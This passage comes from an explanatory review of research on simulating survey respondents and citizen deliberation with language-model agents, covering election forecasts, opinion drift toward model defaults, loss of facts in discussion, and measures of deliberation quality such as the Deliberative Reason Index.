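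Morris and colleagues also found that using newer models, combining models or adding live news did not improve the answers and sometimes made them worse. Accuracy varied most by subject. One system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about Trump's approval constantly, so the answer may appear many times in a model's training data. Local questions, such as whether a particular high street should admit cars, are not polled regularly.

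Digital twins were supposed to fix several of these faults. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the hope that detailed information about each person would restore the variety and accuracy that earlier synthetic data lacked. Results so far have fallen short of that hope. Pew's disappointing samples consisted of digital twins, and Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on.

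Recht asks why we should trust a survey panel over a synthetic sample when the two disagree. People who agree to answer surveys are not a perfect sample either, and pollsters adjust their answers with statistical models. The objection has some force when the gap is 3 or 4 points. But only an extraordinarily bad survey could account for a gap of 45 points on tax benefits, or for agents that are five or more times as likely as real neighbours to agree on their top two policies.

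### Elections as a test

An election largely avoids Recht's objection because officials count the votes. Several simulations have matched the official results of past elections. *FlockVote* (2025), for example, reproduced the result of the 2024 US presidential election.

Matching an election result is weak evidence that the agents think like voters. When only two candidates can win, a random guess picks the winner half the time. If a model was trained after the election, its training data includes the winner and probably also how each state and age group voted. The model could use those reports to fill in the votes of a thousand personas without being able to predict how any of them would respond to a new question. Older training data won't include the result but may well include months of polls. Researchers who know the result can also keep adjusting the prompt until the simulation matches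 it. Prompts can shift the simulated vote substantially, as when Kang's changes sharply cut the progressive vote among simulated Korean moderates.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 allowed a fairer test. Verasight simulated 14 competitive Senate races and froze its forecasts five weeks before the vote. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a table that divides the population into 21 million types. It had adjusted the table to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol then estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. Verasight compared preliminary returns with its forecasts and with the polling averages from the day it froze them.

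The synthetic forecasts were right about the winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polling averages in 10. Verasight also calculated the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties, which gives large misses more weight. It was 8.3 points for the synthetic forecasts and 6.4 for the polls. Both erred towards the Republicans, the synthetic forecasts by an average of 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8.

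This lean accounts for most of the difference between the two methods, because the squared error splits into two parts:

(overall error)² = (average lean)² + (scatter around the lean)²

The scatter is about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, a difference of less than a point could easily be due to chance. The agents seem to have distinguished between states nearly as well as the polls did, but misjudged the overall political mood that year.

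Verasight would lose business if synthetic polls worked, and it built the synthetic system that lost. A company with the opposite interest might have built a better one. Even so, the synthetic method did fairly well, losing by a modest margin to polls that did not perform well that year themselves. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, notes that pre-election polls pointed in the right direction but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

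A simulation of that year's elections to the House of Representatives erred the other way. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their agents biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. The agents then followed a series of steps, based on research into how people answer survey questions, to decide whether to vote and for whom. They favoured the Democrats more than agents given only demographics did. This shift was in the direction of the real polls but went much too far, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, against 8.7 in the polling average. The polls' own shortfall probably explains part of that ten-point gap, but Jonaitis and colleagues also describe a persistent leftward bias.

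Thus one simulation leaned Republican and the other Democratic, though both modelled the same electorate in the same autumn. The lean apparently depends on how researchers build the personas and what they let the agents read, so they can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed leftward lean. They also can't know its size in advance for a question that nobody will ever vote on.

The evidence on group differences is mixed as well. Verasight's synthetic voters usually got the direction of the differences right, with a correlation of 0.79 between their group results and those of the CNN Voter Poll, but they made the differences too small. Pew found the simulated differences too large, and in the Korean surveys their direction was close to random. The subject matter may explain some of this. Party loyalty shapes how Americans vote, and models have much more information about which groups favour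 which party than about whether older Koreans prefer tax benefits to cash. When Jang and colleagues recreated a real deliberative poll on nuclear reactors, using personas that included party affiliation, the models usually identified which of two clearly different groups was more supportive but misjudged the groups' levels of support by 10 to 32 points on average.

Verasight's results fit this explanation. Its agents were least accurate for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024, all groups without a firm tie to a party. Questions put to a citizens' assembly often have no obvious party position, so much of the public may resemble these groups more than it resembles loyal partisans.

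Recht separates predicting a number from measuring what people think, and considers language models excellent at prediction. One of his examples is work by Eva Vivalt in which models forecast the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy. To forecast a referendum, a model has to get only one total right. In a simulated deliberation, six agents have to disagree about the same things that six residents would, for similar reasons, and getting the total right does not ensure that they will.

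Researchers can avoid some of these errors by taking the agents' starting positions from a survey instead of the model. In some of their discussion experiments, Jang and colleagues assigned each persona a side at random, with probabilities based on how people in its demographic groups had answered. This method requires a survey on the same question. A town council with such a survey already knows what its residents think, so it would need the simulation only to learn what they might think after talking to each other.

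## How the discussion is run, and whether agents respond to one another

To learn what residents would think after talking to each other, a council needs agents that change their minds because of what they hear. Agents in simulated discussions often change their minds, but finding out why takes some care because the way researchers set up the conversation affects the answer.

### A discussion step by step

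Jang and colleagues follow a protocol from *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), which staged arguments between simulated Republicans and Democrats. In their version, the researchers:

1. Ask agents in private which of two positions they are closer to, and put three from each side in a "room".
2. Draw a random speaking order for the round.
3. Give each agent in turn its persona, the question, the two positions and the transcript, and ask for two to four sentences.
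4. Repeat the private question with the transcript in the prompt.
5. Return to step 2 until the room has completed three rounds.

An agent has no memory beyond its prompt, and the prompt leaves out the private answers. In round two, an agent therefore has no record of which side it chose in round one unless it stated its choice during the discussion. This helps explain several of the findings.

Other studies run the discussion differently. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, agents sometimes read everyone's contributions and sometimes only those that reach them along a chain or a branching tree. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, has each model state its current answer in the same output as its reply, so there is no separate survey. Qian's models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when told to seek common ground, but in only 10% to 19% when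 told to stress-test each other's positions, so agreement in a transcript may result from a single line of the prompt.

The number of rounds seems to matter less for opinions. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that opinions shifted most in the first round and little after the third, so they stopped after three rounds in most of their experiments.

### Mediators and ranked arguments

Agents can communicate through a mediator instead of talking to each other directly. Gudiño-Rosero used this setup with agents for 138 Swiss members of parliament, built from their votes, speeches and documents between 2003 and 2023. For each of 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, every agent from a party wrote a position statement tied to how the real lawmaker had voted, and these statements did not change afterwards.

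Then, in each of five rounds, the mediator, another language model, drafted four versions of a "bridging statement" for the whole party, each at most 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Each agent reported what a draft got right, left out and distorted, and gave a one-sentence verdict. A program turned the verdict into a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing its meaning with five reference sentences, since models asked directly for a number tend to choose the middle of the scale. The draft with the highest average rating won the round, and the criticisms went back to the mediator.

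To check whether the statements represented minorities within a party, Gudiño-Rosero sorted its lawmakers into factions by their voting records and calculated:

coverage = factions with an average rating of at least 3.75 ÷ all factions

A faction of two lawmakers counts as much as a faction of twenty. After five rounds, the mediator's statements clearly covered more factions than the party's own press release on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for The Centre, but on only 3 of 7 for the Evangelical People's Party. The comparison favours the mediator, because it revised its drafts to satisfy the same agents that scored them, while the parties wrote their press releases to persuade voters. The agents were also less reliable for some parties than others. Their ratings of press releases correlated at 0.68 with ratings based on the lawmakers' own later speeches for the Social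 Democrats, but at only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

In a version without a mediator, each agent drafted a statement for the party and the best-rated draft won. Coverage was lower than with a mediator in all three parties Gudiño-Rosero tested, so a mediator seems useful for finding wording that a divided group can accept. But the design can't show how anyone would be persuaded, because no agent's position changes.

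The simulator in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) replaces conversation with a list of arguments. A thousand simulated voters vote one after another on a proposal such as a basic income. Each sees up to 20 arguments for and 20 against, ranked mainly by how many earlier voters endorsed them. After voting, on average half endorse a listed argument, a tenth write their own, and the rest give no reason. The voters act on preset probabilities, much like the formula-driven voters of older simulations, although the simulator is labelled a language-model system.

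Alssadi and colleagues measure how much of the available argument each voter sees:

coverage = different reasons in the voter's list ÷ different reasons submitted so far on that side

The average was 81%. It fell to 46% with lists of five arguments, and lengthening the lists from 20 to 30 added only about 3 points. Early voters fared worst. When 2% of voters wrote their own arguments, about 800 of the 1,000 had voted before the full range of reasons was available, compared with about 150 when 30% did so.

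The simulator draws a random number beforehand to represent each voter's opinion, and the number's sign alone determines the vote. Seeing arguments therefore never changes how someone votes. The simulator can help a designer decide how many arguments to display, but it cannot predict how those arguments would affect opinion.

### Changing sides without hearing anyone

In Jang and colleagues' open discussions, 41% to 50% of agents, depending on the model, ended on the opposite side from where they began. Persuasion may explain these changes, but a model may also change its answer simply because it is asked again or because it writes out its reasons.

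Jang and colleagues used two controls to separate these causes. In one, they asked the private question again without any discussion. In the other, the sealed monologue, the transcript in each agent's prompt contained only its own earlier contributions. They also ran open discussions in which they reminded agents of their starting positions, either with a single line in the first round ("You support ...") or by having them argue for those positions in an opening statement.

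| Condition | What the agent sees | Changed sides (range over six models) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again, no talking | The question | 5–30% |
| Sealed monologue | Its own contributions | 39–44% |
| Open discussion | Everyone's contributions | 41–50% |
| Open discussion, position restated | Everyone's contributions and a one-line reminder | 0–15% |
| Open discussion, position argued first | Everyone's contributions and its own opening statement | 0–13% |

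Asking again changed a fair number of answers, but in both directions, so the rooms stayed close to three against three. The monologues moved agents in a particular direction, and it was nearly always the direction of the open discussions. These are the average results for GPT-6-sol, whose rooms all began with three agents on each side:

| Policy choice | Agents for the first policy after discussion (of 6) | After sealed monologue (of 6) |
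|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties over voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapting to climate change over energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable technology over recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare over better school curricula | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans over reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

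The opponents of cash payments would have come to support them on their own, but someone who read only the discussions would conclude that supporters had persuaded almost all of them.

Averages can hide influence because one room may move up and another down. Jang and colleagues therefore compared each discussion with the matching monologue room by room, and subtracted the difference between two runs of the same monologue. With GPT-6-sol, hearing others changed the final count by 0.32 agents per room beyond that difference. The figure was 1.2 agents on penalties for polluters, the only question that divided its personas fairly evenly. Other agents' arguments may matter more when the model has no strong tendency of its own, though one question is weak evidence.

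### The hold of an agent's own words

A single reminder nearly stopped GPT-6-sol's agents from changing sides. It worked almost as well when researchers had assigned the side as when the agent had chosen it.

To find out why, Jang and colleagues had agents open with an argument for their assigned side, and later surveyed them privately with parts of the transcript removed. When agents saw the full transcript, none left its assigned side. Removing the contributions of another agent on the same side made no difference, but when an agent's own contributions were removed, 47% of agents ended up on the other side. The agents' answers seem to have depended heavily on reading what they had already said.

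Qian found much more stable opinions than Jang and colleagues did, and the same mechanism may explain the stability. Groups of two or three models without personas debated 50 questions from an international opinion survey, and a model's last answer matched its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. But each model could see the group's initial answers, including its own, so the design resembles the restated condition more than the ordinary discussion. Where Qian could read a model's internal probabilities, the model still gave a probability close to 1 to the option it had already stated, even after another model had argued against it.

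Reminding agents of their positions is therefore an easy way to keep them faithful to the preferences they were given, but it can go too far. If no agent ever changes position, the town council learns nothing it didn't already know from its survey. Jang and colleagues also leave open whether a reminder makes an agent more consistent or whether the model treats "You support this side" as an instruction. The quality of the conversation doesn't settle this question, because discussions in which no agent changed position scored about as well on most measures of reasoning and respect as discussions in which many did.

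### Signs that agents do respond

Other experiments show that messages from other agents can have an immediate effect. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) made models answer right after reading such a message, before writing any reasoning of their own. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in debate, it had already switched by that point in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when it reconsidered its answer alone. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The models therefore took in what others wrote, but it is harder to tell whether they weighed the argument or just deferred.

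An experiment can distinguish conformity from persuasion by varying the content of the message. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) shows GPT-4o a bare opinion, an unsupported assertion, irrelevant text, or a plausible but wrong argument about the question. If a bare opinion changed a model's answers as much as a full argument did, the changes would be conformity.

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), the amount of disagreement needed to change an agent's answer depended on whether that answer had been yes or no. Asking "Should the high street close to cars?" may therefore produce a different result from asking "Should the high street stay open to cars?", even with the same simulated residents and arguments.

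### The pull of a default answer

If agents' views shift in the same direction whether or not other agents are present, something in the model must be causing the shift. Taubenfeld and colleagues described this effect in 2024, using GPT-3.5 and two other models that are now old. They set up three-way debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration between a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". The agents privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The partisans' ratings drifted towards those of the default agent, which hardly changed.

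The agents still drifted when the researchers removed the default agent, so they can't simply have been following it. Republican agents paired with each other also became more moderate, whereas real people tend to become more extreme when they talk only to those who agree with them. When the researchers trained a model on 2,000 answers written from one partisan perspective and ran debates with the same personas, the agents drifted towards the new bias.

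Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimated how much of the movement comes from the other speaker. Pairs of agents discussed 12 statements, and their opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers modelled each change of opinion as a sum:

change = a × (partner's view − own view)
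 + b × (model's default − own view)
 + c × (2 − own view)
 + d × (first speaker's opening view − own view)

The first term is the persuasion rule that Mehra and colleagues wrote by hand for their simulated voters. The second is the pull toward the model's default position, the third is its tendency to agree with any statement, and the fourth, which applies only to the second speaker, is the first speaker's influence. The weights shrink as the conversation goes on. To separate the second term from the third, the researchers also asked about the opposite of each statement. A model with a default position on the issue reverses its answer, while a model that tends to agree with any statement agrees with both versions.

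Suppose an agent at −1 talks to a partner at +1, the model's default is +2, a is 0.2, and b is 0.3. Ignoring the last two terms, the agent moves by 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.3 points and ends at +0.3. An observer would see the agent cross to its partner's side of the scale, although the partner accounts for less than a third of the movement.

In all six models that Brockers and colleagues tested, the pull of the default explained more of the change in opinion than any other single term. The partner's influence was relatively larger in the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but these two also changed their opinions least. None of the six reasoned step by step before answering, so newer models may behave differently.

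The default answer that agents move toward in discussion can differ from the one the model gives without a persona. In the private survey, GPT-6-sol almost never put adapting to climate change before the energy transition when it had no persona, but almost always did when it had a full Korean one. In the discussion rooms, nearly every agent ended up putting adaptation first, the answer the model usually gives for this kind of person. A researcher therefore can't predict where a discussion will end just by questioning the model without a persona.

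Starting opinions often had little effect on a room's final opinions. On the childcare question, Jang and colleagues filled some rooms with GPT-6-luna agents that all preferred better school curricula. After three rounds, all six preferred more childcare instead.

### A real poll on two nuclear reactors

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether the government should resume or halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues could therefore compare each stage of a simulation with a real result.

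For each model, they built 498 agents from real first-wave records, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. The prompt gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read two short summaries of equal length, one for each side, and answered again. They then held three rounds of discussion in 83 groups of six. The same agents also went through the sealed monologue.

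The table shows the percentage for resuming construction, leaving out anyone who chose neither side:

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-6-luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
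| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 |

The panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. Information moved the panel slightly towards resuming and five of the models towards halting. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were close to the panel's figure after the information stage only because they had started too high and were still falling. The discussions and monologues again finished fairly close together, at most 9 points apart.

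The panel's figure held steady at 59%, but the share of members who were undecided fell from 36% at the first survey to 3% by the end. The main simulation had no undecided option. When Jang and colleagues added one, between 11% and 67% of agents were undecided at the start, depending on the model, and between 0% and 27% after the discussion. A model can therefore misjudge both the balance between the two sides and how many people are undecided.

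Telling agents how their real counterparts had answered the first survey brought the final figures closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%, but mostly because agents adopted the positions they were given. When the counterpart's answer differed from the agent's own view after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% of agents ended on the side the researchers had given them.

#### Who said it

Jang and colleagues also tested whether an argument's effect depends on its source. They showed each agent one argument against its current position and changed only the label. These are the percentages that switched sides:

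| Label on the argument | GPT-6-sol | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last contribution | 93 | 81–93 |
| No source | 75 | 36–91 |
| An expert who has studied the issue | 34 | 15–76 |
| Another participant in the group | 18 | 10–57 |

Five of the six models were persuaded more often by an expert than by a fellow participant, which is reasonable. More surprisingly, an argument with no source persuaded more agents than the same argument from an expert. The low persuasion rate for participants may help explain why discussions resemble monologues, because every argument from another agent in a room is labelled as coming from a participant.

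In the top row, nearly all the agents abandoned their position for an opposing argument that was labeled as their own. They couldn't see their earlier private answers, which a person would probably have remembered, so they relied on the label as the best evidence of what they thought.

#### A fictional power plant

The poll is in the models' training data. When asked directly, all six models answered correctly that the panel had recommended resuming construction. To check whether this exposure affected the results, the researchers renamed the reactors Garam units 1 and 2, removed the date and disguised the nearby places.

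No model came more than 2 points closer to the real outcome, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45% to 19%. Its agents' support before they received any information also fell, from 70% to 43%, so the real name had apparently made them more likely to favour resuming. The disguise was incomplete, because the summaries still mentioned a local earthquake and the project's actual costs. But remembering the panel's decision should have helped the models to match it, so it can't explain why they reached the opposite conclusion.

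#### What the comparison leaves out

The real participants had three days of expert presentations, questions and moderated discussion. Each agent read two paragraphs and spoke three times, for two to four sentences each time. A fuller process for the agents might have worked better, and Jang and colleagues treat the test as a comparison with the whole session.

The model also had very little information about each person, only five facts. The records don't show, for example, whether someone worried more about electricity bills or earthquakes, so the model had to invent the concerns each agent brought to the discussion. The organisers released individual answers only for the first survey, so nobody can check whether the right kinds of people changed their minds. Groups of six may behave differently from larger ones, and this is a single poll in one country. It does show that real records and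 a realistic sequence of stages are not enough.

### Facts that disappear

Discussion affects what agents mention much more clearly than which side they take. *The Deliberative Illusion* breaks the background to an issue into short factual statements and marks those whose omission could change someone's judgement. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After every round, another model checks which facts still appear in the agents' contributions. The test covers 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories.

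Before the discussion, the agents could together state nearly all the important facts. On the news stories, after three rounds in which every agent read all the others, GPT-4.1's agents mentioned 32% of those facts, Gemini 3's 65% and Qwen 3.5's 72%. GPT-4.1's agents lost 68% of the important facts in discussion but only 19% over three rounds without interaction, so most of the loss came from the exchange itself. This is the opposite of the result from the sealed monologue.

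Some of this loss is harmless. People in a meeting don't repeat every fact in every round, and an agent that stops mentioning a fact may still be able to read it in the transcript. But the facts that remained tended to be the more general ones. For 58% of the news stories, a model judged that the facts still being mentioned after three rounds would give a misleading picture of the issue. In the high-street discussion, agents might keep mentioning that "businesses have concerns" but drop "vans can unload before ten", which the delivery driver's vote depends on.

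Telling agents to be stubborn kept their opinions from converging but did little to prevent the loss of facts. A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT models. Mixing models may not explain the difference, because the models in the mixed group average about 56% when each discusses only with copies of itself.

A more direct remedy is to keep the original material available to the agents. Gudiño-Rosero's mediator has every lawmaker's position statement in its prompt for all five rounds, so a point dropped from one draft can return in the next. For direct discussion, *The Deliberative Illusion* similarly suggests giving agents a shared record of the evidence to check before they settle on a conclusion.

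## Whether discussion preserves disagreement

A group of agents can lose important facts and minority views even when its discussion is courteous and well argued, so researchers who judge the discussion by how it reads will probably not notice what was lost.

### What discourse scores measure

Political scientists introduced the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 to grade parliamentary debate. A coder, who may now be a language model, reads each contribution and gives it points. Jang and colleagues had three models grade 630 contributions on four scales:

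- Justification (0 to 3): how well the speaker supports a position with reasons.
- Content (0 to 2): whether the reasons appeal to one group's interest, to the common good, or to neither.
- Respect (0 to 2): how the speaker treats other groups, their demands and their counterarguments.
- Reciprocity (0 or 1): whether the contribution responds to a specific earlier point.

They also had models grade monologues written in isolation, and had to drop only the reciprocity scale. An agent can therefore get full marks for justification, content and respect without any other participants.

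Good scores still matter, because a discussion made up of insults and bare assertions is unlikely to teach anyone much. But Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) object in *How Deliberation Happens* that the Discourse Quality Index measures procedure but not whether participants weigh all the relevant considerations. Their alternative, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), compares participants' opinions before and after the discussion and doesn't score the discussion itself.

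### Disagreeing for reasons both sides understand

To calculate the DRI, researchers give participants a private survey before and after the discussion. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policies. If two people share an understanding of the issue, they should differ over policy about as much as they differ over the considerations.

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two people's answers are. It is 1 if they put everything in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. *The Deliberative Deficit* gives the index as

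DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ n) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Cᵢ is participant i's ratings of the considerations, and Pᵢ is that participant's ranking of the policies. The sum is over all n pairs of participants.

Take the retired shopkeeper and the student who cycles, and suppose that they order five considerations from most agreed (1) to least agreed (5):

| Consideration | Shopkeeper | Student |
|---|---|---|
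| Most customers come by car | 1 | 5 |
| Drivers have as much right to the street as anyone | 2 | 4 |
| Traffic makes the street too noisy | 3 | 2 |
| Exhaust fumes make the air unhealthy | 4 | 3 |
| The street is dangerous for cyclists | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences between the two columns add up to 38, so ρ for the considerations is 1 − (6 × 38) ÷ (5 × 24) = −0.9. On policy, the shopkeeper ranks the options open, weekends, closed and the student ranks them in reverse, so ρ is −1. The gap between the two correlations is 0.1, and the index for this pair is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. The two disagree about nearly everything, but their disagreement over the street is about what one would expect from how differently they rank the considerations.

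Now suppose both move weekend closure to first place and leave everything else as it was. The correlation between their policy rankings rises to 0.5, the gap grows to 1.4, and the index falls to −1.8. (*The Deliberative Deficit* gives the range as −1 to 1, but two correlations can differ by as much as 2, so a single pair can score below −1.) The fall is a useful warning if the two gave in to pressure, but it seems unfair if they knowingly accepted a compromise, which is a legitimate way to settle a disagreement.

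Among real people, the index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues examined. In an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. At the start, the jurors agreed much more about the considerations than about the road, which the researchers blame on misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers. In a Swedish study, the index rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice.

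Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the index, because people would come to agree on policy without agreeing on the considerations. Conforming on both would raise the index, but participants answer in private and have no social reason to conform. This defence doesn't hold for agents, because five copies of one model can give the same private answers without any social pressure. If all their answers are identical, every gap is zero and the group scores a perfect 1 before anyone has spoken. A high score therefore means little unless the group began with varied views.

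Scores from different studies may not be comparable either, because *deliberr*, a software package for calculating the index, offers both an original and an adjusted formula (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026).

### Agents in twelve citizens' assemblies

In *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch*, Flechtner (2026) applied the index to groups of agents. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports the results and adds a smaller experiment. Each group had five agents, and the topics came from 12 real citizens' assemblies. The 11 model configurations used 2025 models from five families, some with step-by-step reasoning, and two of the configurations mixed families. Flechtner ran each configuration on every topic five times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs.

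Only 1,320 runs contained a discussion, because in one of the three conditions the agents answered the survey twice without talking. In the other two, agents were told to deliberate and talked for two rounds. In one of these, they were also told to show respect, give reasons and avoid reaching consensus too early.

DelibSim, which *Can LLMs deliberate?* presents as a new benchmark, is the same experiment under another name. The paper reports the same 1,980 runs, 11 configurations and 12 topics, with matching results, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings.

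| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Change in the Deliberative Reason Index | +0.099 | +0.029 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The agents' figures in the last three rows come from the more detailed prompt. Flechtner measures diversity by treating each participant's standardised survey answers as the coordinates of a point and averaging the distances between all pairs of points.

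The agents' discussions scored about as high as human ones on AQuA, an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index. The human score comes from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll on other topics, so the comparison is loose. Flechtner also describes the transcripts as respectful and elaborate but lacking real disagreement. Agents that seemed to disagree were usually developing separate aspects of a position they shared.

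The agents' gain on the index was less than a third of the human gain, and its confidence interval, from −0.004 to 0.076, includes zero. Agents that start out alike may already have a high score and little room to improve. The comparison condition, in which agents answered the survey twice, also doesn't show how they would have answered after writing out their own reasons alone. In sealed monologues, doing so was enough to change many answers.

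Flechtner finds that discussion helped most on concrete local questions and did harm on ethically contested ones. The index rose by about 0.24 on whether to replace a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Twelve topics are too few to establish this pattern, and the bridge is an odd example of a question free of values, since one of the study's personas calls replacing it "an act of cultural erasure".

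Low starting diversity was to be expected in most groups, because all five agents ran on the same model with the same instructions and no personas, and Flechtner had set the model to give its most likely answer. The mixed groups are more informative because their agents ran on models from different developers. Their starting diversity was about 9.5, still only half the human level.

Flechtner's agents drifted slightly apart, whereas agents in other experiments moved together. Their starting positions probably explain the difference. Flechtner's agents started close together and had little room to converge, while Jang and colleagues started with three agents on each side.

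### When the agents start with different views

The obvious remedy is to give the agents different personas, which Flechtner tried in a pilot of 60 discussions on three of the topics. For each assembly, the personas represented five clusters of real participants who had rated the considerations similarly, and every group contained one agent from each.

Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure of 18.8. The design probably exaggerated the disagreement, because it based each persona on the five considerations on which its cluster differed most from the average participant, and it gave every cluster one agent regardless of size. On the topic of energy, a cluster of one person had as much weight as a cluster of 14.

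The added variety did not make the agents change as people do. Among people, agreement about the considerations increased (their average correlation rose by 0.077), and agreement about policy increased more (0.104). The agents' agreement about the considerations rose by a similar amount, 0.066, but their agreement about policy did not change. The agents' index fell by 0.058, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

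In the high-street discussion, this would mean the shopkeeper's agent comes to rate noise as more important but ranks the three options as before. Flechtner suggests that agents adjust their considerations to match the policies they prefer. A simpler explanation, that agents politely concede points and then vote as their personas imply, fits the figures equally well. The setup may have encouraged this, because the instructions told agents to keep to their assigned viewpoint throughout and the final survey showed them their earlier answers. But agents could also see their earlier ratings of the considerations, and they changed those.

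### Two causes of artificial consensus

Agents that run on the same model share its training data and habits of reasoning, whatever their personas. To measure how strongly this affects the outcome, *The Deliberative Illusion* put each question directly to the model and compared its answer with the majority view of its agents after discussion. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the kind of question and who could hear whom. Each question had only two possible answers, so chance alone would produce a match about half the time. The model's own preference therefore had a noticeable influence in most set-ups and only a slight one in the weakest.

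The other cause is debate capture, in which the majority's arguments win over an agent with a minority view. Ariel Sela, who names both causes in *Preserving Disagreement*, found that small models give way easily. When agents that had ranked three policies read one another's criticisms, they switched to whichever policy had escaped criticism, often one that none of them had supported. A single relevant counterargument could be enough to make an agent switch. Asking agents to check their own reasoning changed no votes in ten runs. The agents either kept their position unchanged or abandoned it completely.

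A researcher can counter the first problem by using different models and the second by keeping agents apart. Sela's simulation, the AI Council, does both.

### A different model for each value

In the AI Council, three agents each argue for a different policy. Each agent presents its case, criticises the other two policies and responds to criticism of its own policy. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the policies without seeing one another's views. Each evaluator judges by an assigned value, such as security, simplicity or performance.

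Sela ran 25 debates on each of two questions with every agent using the same small model, Mistral-7B. In another 35 debates on each question, each evaluator used a different small model. Sela had tested the models beforehand and paired each value with a model whose answers used many of the words characteristic of that value, such as "safety" and "proven" for security.

The main measure is first-choice concentration:

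concentration = (v − 7/3) ÷ (7 − 7/3)

Here v is the number of evaluators, out of seven, who share the most popular first choice. Unanimity gives 100%, and the most even split possible, three votes to two to two, gives 14.3%. (The paper prints the formula with 7/3 rounded down to 2, but its results fit the version above.)

| Set-up | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all | 70.9% | 46.0% |
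| A different model for each evaluator | 46.1% | 22.9% |
| Different models, weighted votes | 40.8% | 26.6% |

When the models differed, average support for the leading policy fell from 5.6 evaluators to 4.5 on child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. Public housing won 23 of 25 housing debates with one model but 12 of 35 with seven. Rent control won 15 of those 35 debates, deregulation won 3, and 5 were ties.

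The drop is large, but it doesn't show that the new disagreement came from the assigned values. Three of the seven evaluators were assigned the same value, security, but behaved differently because they ran on different models. One consistently backed established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela takes this as evidence that using different models works, but it also shows that some of the disagreement came from the models. That part of the disagreement is as artificial as the consensus it replaced. Because the one-model version used only Mistral-7B, the comparison can't show whether seven copies of another model would have agreed as often.

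The evaluators also never talked to one another. The AI Council therefore shows that different models reach different conclusions after reading the same debate, but not whether they would still disagree after a discussion. Sela did not have evaluators rank the policies without reading the debate, so the results don't show how much the debate swayed them.

#### Weighting votes by reasoning

Sela next tried to reduce the influence of evaluators that had lost sight of their values. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each evaluator's reasoning and the definition of its value, but not its ranking. It then gave the reasoning a coherence score from 0 to 1 for how well it followed from the value. The scores served as weights in a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, in this case 2 for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

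policy's score = Σ (evaluator's coherence × points from that evaluator)

An evaluator with a coherence of 0.6 therefore gives its first choice 1.2 points instead of 2.

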